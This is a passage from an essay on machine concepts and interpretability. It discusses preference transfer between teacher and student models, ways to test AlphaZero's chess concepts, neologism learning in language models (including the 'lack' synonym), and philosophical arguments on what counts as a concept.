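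| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Between models with different architectures, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 4% of runs ahead of every control. Some transfer therefore remains, but it is much weaker and rarer than between copies of the same model.

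Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be very crude. They replaced the numbers in the lessons with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher had started a sequence with each number. When the teacher was built on the same model as the student, Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they had from the original lessons. A researcher who knew only that the student had learned the preference might assume the signal was much subtler.

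In chess, the student could be one of the networks that play at grandmaster level without search. If it learned a concept from AlphaZero's prototypes, the concept would be unlikely to be an accident of AlphaZero's weights. Measuring whether the student's results improve would be even better. After the lessons, it could play from new positions that exemplify the concept, against a copy that had studied other AlphaZero positions of similar difficulty. About 800 games would give an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 55%. A network could easily play that many games, which would be impractical for a grandmaster.

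This test could still accept prototypes that taught generally good chess rather than one particular idea. It could also reject a real concept that suited AlphaZero's architecture or was useful only with its search. People might find such a concept no harder to learn than the ones that passed.

Success would not show that people could learn the concept either. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues in which AI agents developed their own codes for working together. The agents achieved near-perfect results with these codes, but people found the codes hard to interpret.

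### Concepts that several networks discover

Researchers could also check whether separately trained networks arrive at the same concept without being taught it. They disagree about how much networks converge in general. Huh and colleagues hypothesised that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence of convergence after correcting for model size, though the models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

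If a concept recurs across networks, it is probably not an accident of one network's weights. But networks that train on the same data can learn the same quirk. If a hospital puts a label on its cancer patients' scans, image classifiers trained on those scans might all learn to detect the label. Separate runs of AlphaZero would reduce this problem because each would generate its own games, but they would still share a search method and a board representation.

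Requiring recurrence would also reject a discovery that only one network made. The winning strategy in the online puzzle experiment would have failed this requirement, because only one person in the human-only populations discovered it unaided.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that convergence does not imply that people can interpret the result. Networks may converge on a distinction because it is useful for their task, whether or not a person could learn it. Similarly, two programmers who compute the same chess endgame table will agree on every entry, including wins hundreds of moves long that no grandmaster can follow.

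Still, recurring concepts may be easier for people to learn than other concepts. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. If so, keeping only recurring concepts would tend to select human-like ones, which would bias the results in much the same way as testing with human learners.

### New words and the "lack" answer

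A concept is awkward to study if nobody can refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts. These words would be shorter than full descriptions and could combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar one. When a network seems to track sentiment, one proposal is to call what it tracks "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by the word.

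Researchers tested the idea on language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They added a list for a new word, put the word into requests, and adjusted only the numbers in that list until the model gave the kind of answer they wanted.

In one experiment, researchers had Google's model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they used the new word to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for extremely not "good" ones. The difference is modest, but Gemma gave most answers a 4 anyway.

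In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples.

They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new words. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, another Google model, had not been trained on the new word, but its median answer also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. They call a word like this a "machine-only synonym", because people see it as seemingly unrelated to the new word, but it has a similar effect on the model.

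"Lack" is an odd label for a familiar concept, brevity, which the researchers had chosen themselves by training the new word on short answers. The label makes some sense, since an answer that lacks most of the usual detail is short. Gemma had also described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its other synonyms included "absence" and "void". Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that "lack" matched the terse tone of the examples better than a request for a single sentence did.

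More natural words shortened answers more. Asking for a "statement" answer produced 7.0 sentences on average, and asking for an "assertion" answer produced 13.1. Asking for a "record" answer produced 42.8, almost the same as usual, so the oddness of a request does not by itself shorten answers.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on a different model, Mistral 7B. Their new word for short answers cut the average answer from 303.1 words to 53.0, but the model gave ordinary synonyms for it, such as "brief" and "succinct". For a word that meant child-friendly answers, the model sometimes invented terms such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, so invented terms are poor evidence that the model has a strange concept.

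Another of the new words comes closer to a machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, but only 28% when given five examples instead. People can define this property in a sentence, but they would probably struggle to recognise it by reading the answers.

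Hewitt and colleagues check a synonym by putting it into a request and measuring its effect on the model. This shows whether the word produces the intended change, but not whether it is accurate. "Lack" passes as a synonym for "brief", but "detailed" fails as a synonym for "long" because Gemma's answers became about 6% shorter when the researchers asked for detailed ones.

The new words can capture incidental features of the examples. If all the short answers had also been about cooking, the word might have come to mean both "short" and "about cooking". The method could also reject a real concept if one list of numbers was not enough to make the model act on it.

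Most of these experiments began with examples of something people already understood. *We're Talking Past Our Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting from a direction in a model's activations and teaching the model a word for it. The direction it used was supposed to represent evil, so its author also knew what to expect. But the same approach could name a direction that nobody has managed to interpret.

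### Concepts and useful regularities

If a structure passed every test that does not require human understanding, a sceptic could still call it a useful statistical regularity rather than a concept, because nobody could say what it was about. King safety, by contrast, is about the dangers that kings face.

People can misjudge content even when they have words for it. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match structures inside language models to categories such as belief and desire are too fragile. Researchers would have even less basis for judging content they have no words for.

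Pierucci and colleagues reply that the structure tracks something and has a causal role, which is all they require of a representation. This seems right up to a point. AlphaZero was already using information about king safety before McGrath and colleagues found it there. It would be strange if that information had been a mere regularity and became a concept only when a person recognised it.

But a regularity can play a causal role and still be something we would hesitate to call a concept. The label on the hospital's scans tracks something and changes the classifier's output. It would even meet the definition in the AlphaZero study, since it helps with the task and another network could learn to use it. Researchers could check for such regularities without anyone having to understand the concept. They could test the classifier on scans from a hospital that doesn't use the label, or check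 whether a chess concept still leads to good moves in positions unlike those in AlphaZero's games.

The sceptic may also be drawing too sharp a line. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, defines concepts without reference to people. Hu treats an agent's experience as information that can be split into parts, x₁ to xₙ. The parts count as concepts if each can be recovered from the others, which Hu writes roughly as

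K(xᵢ | all the other parts) ≈ 0 for every i

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces xᵢ from the other parts. A simple case is three bits, each of which is 1 exactly when the other two differ. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, any two of them determine the third.

The condition is easy to meet, since any piece of information and an exact copy of it would pass. Hu therefore also prefers splits that add as little repetition as possible. A good concept then helps to describe experience briefly, and another agent with similar experience can reconstruct it from a small hint. On this view, a concept is a kind of regularity, and a machine could have one that no person understood. However, no program can calculate K in general, so researchers could apply the definition to a real network only approximately.
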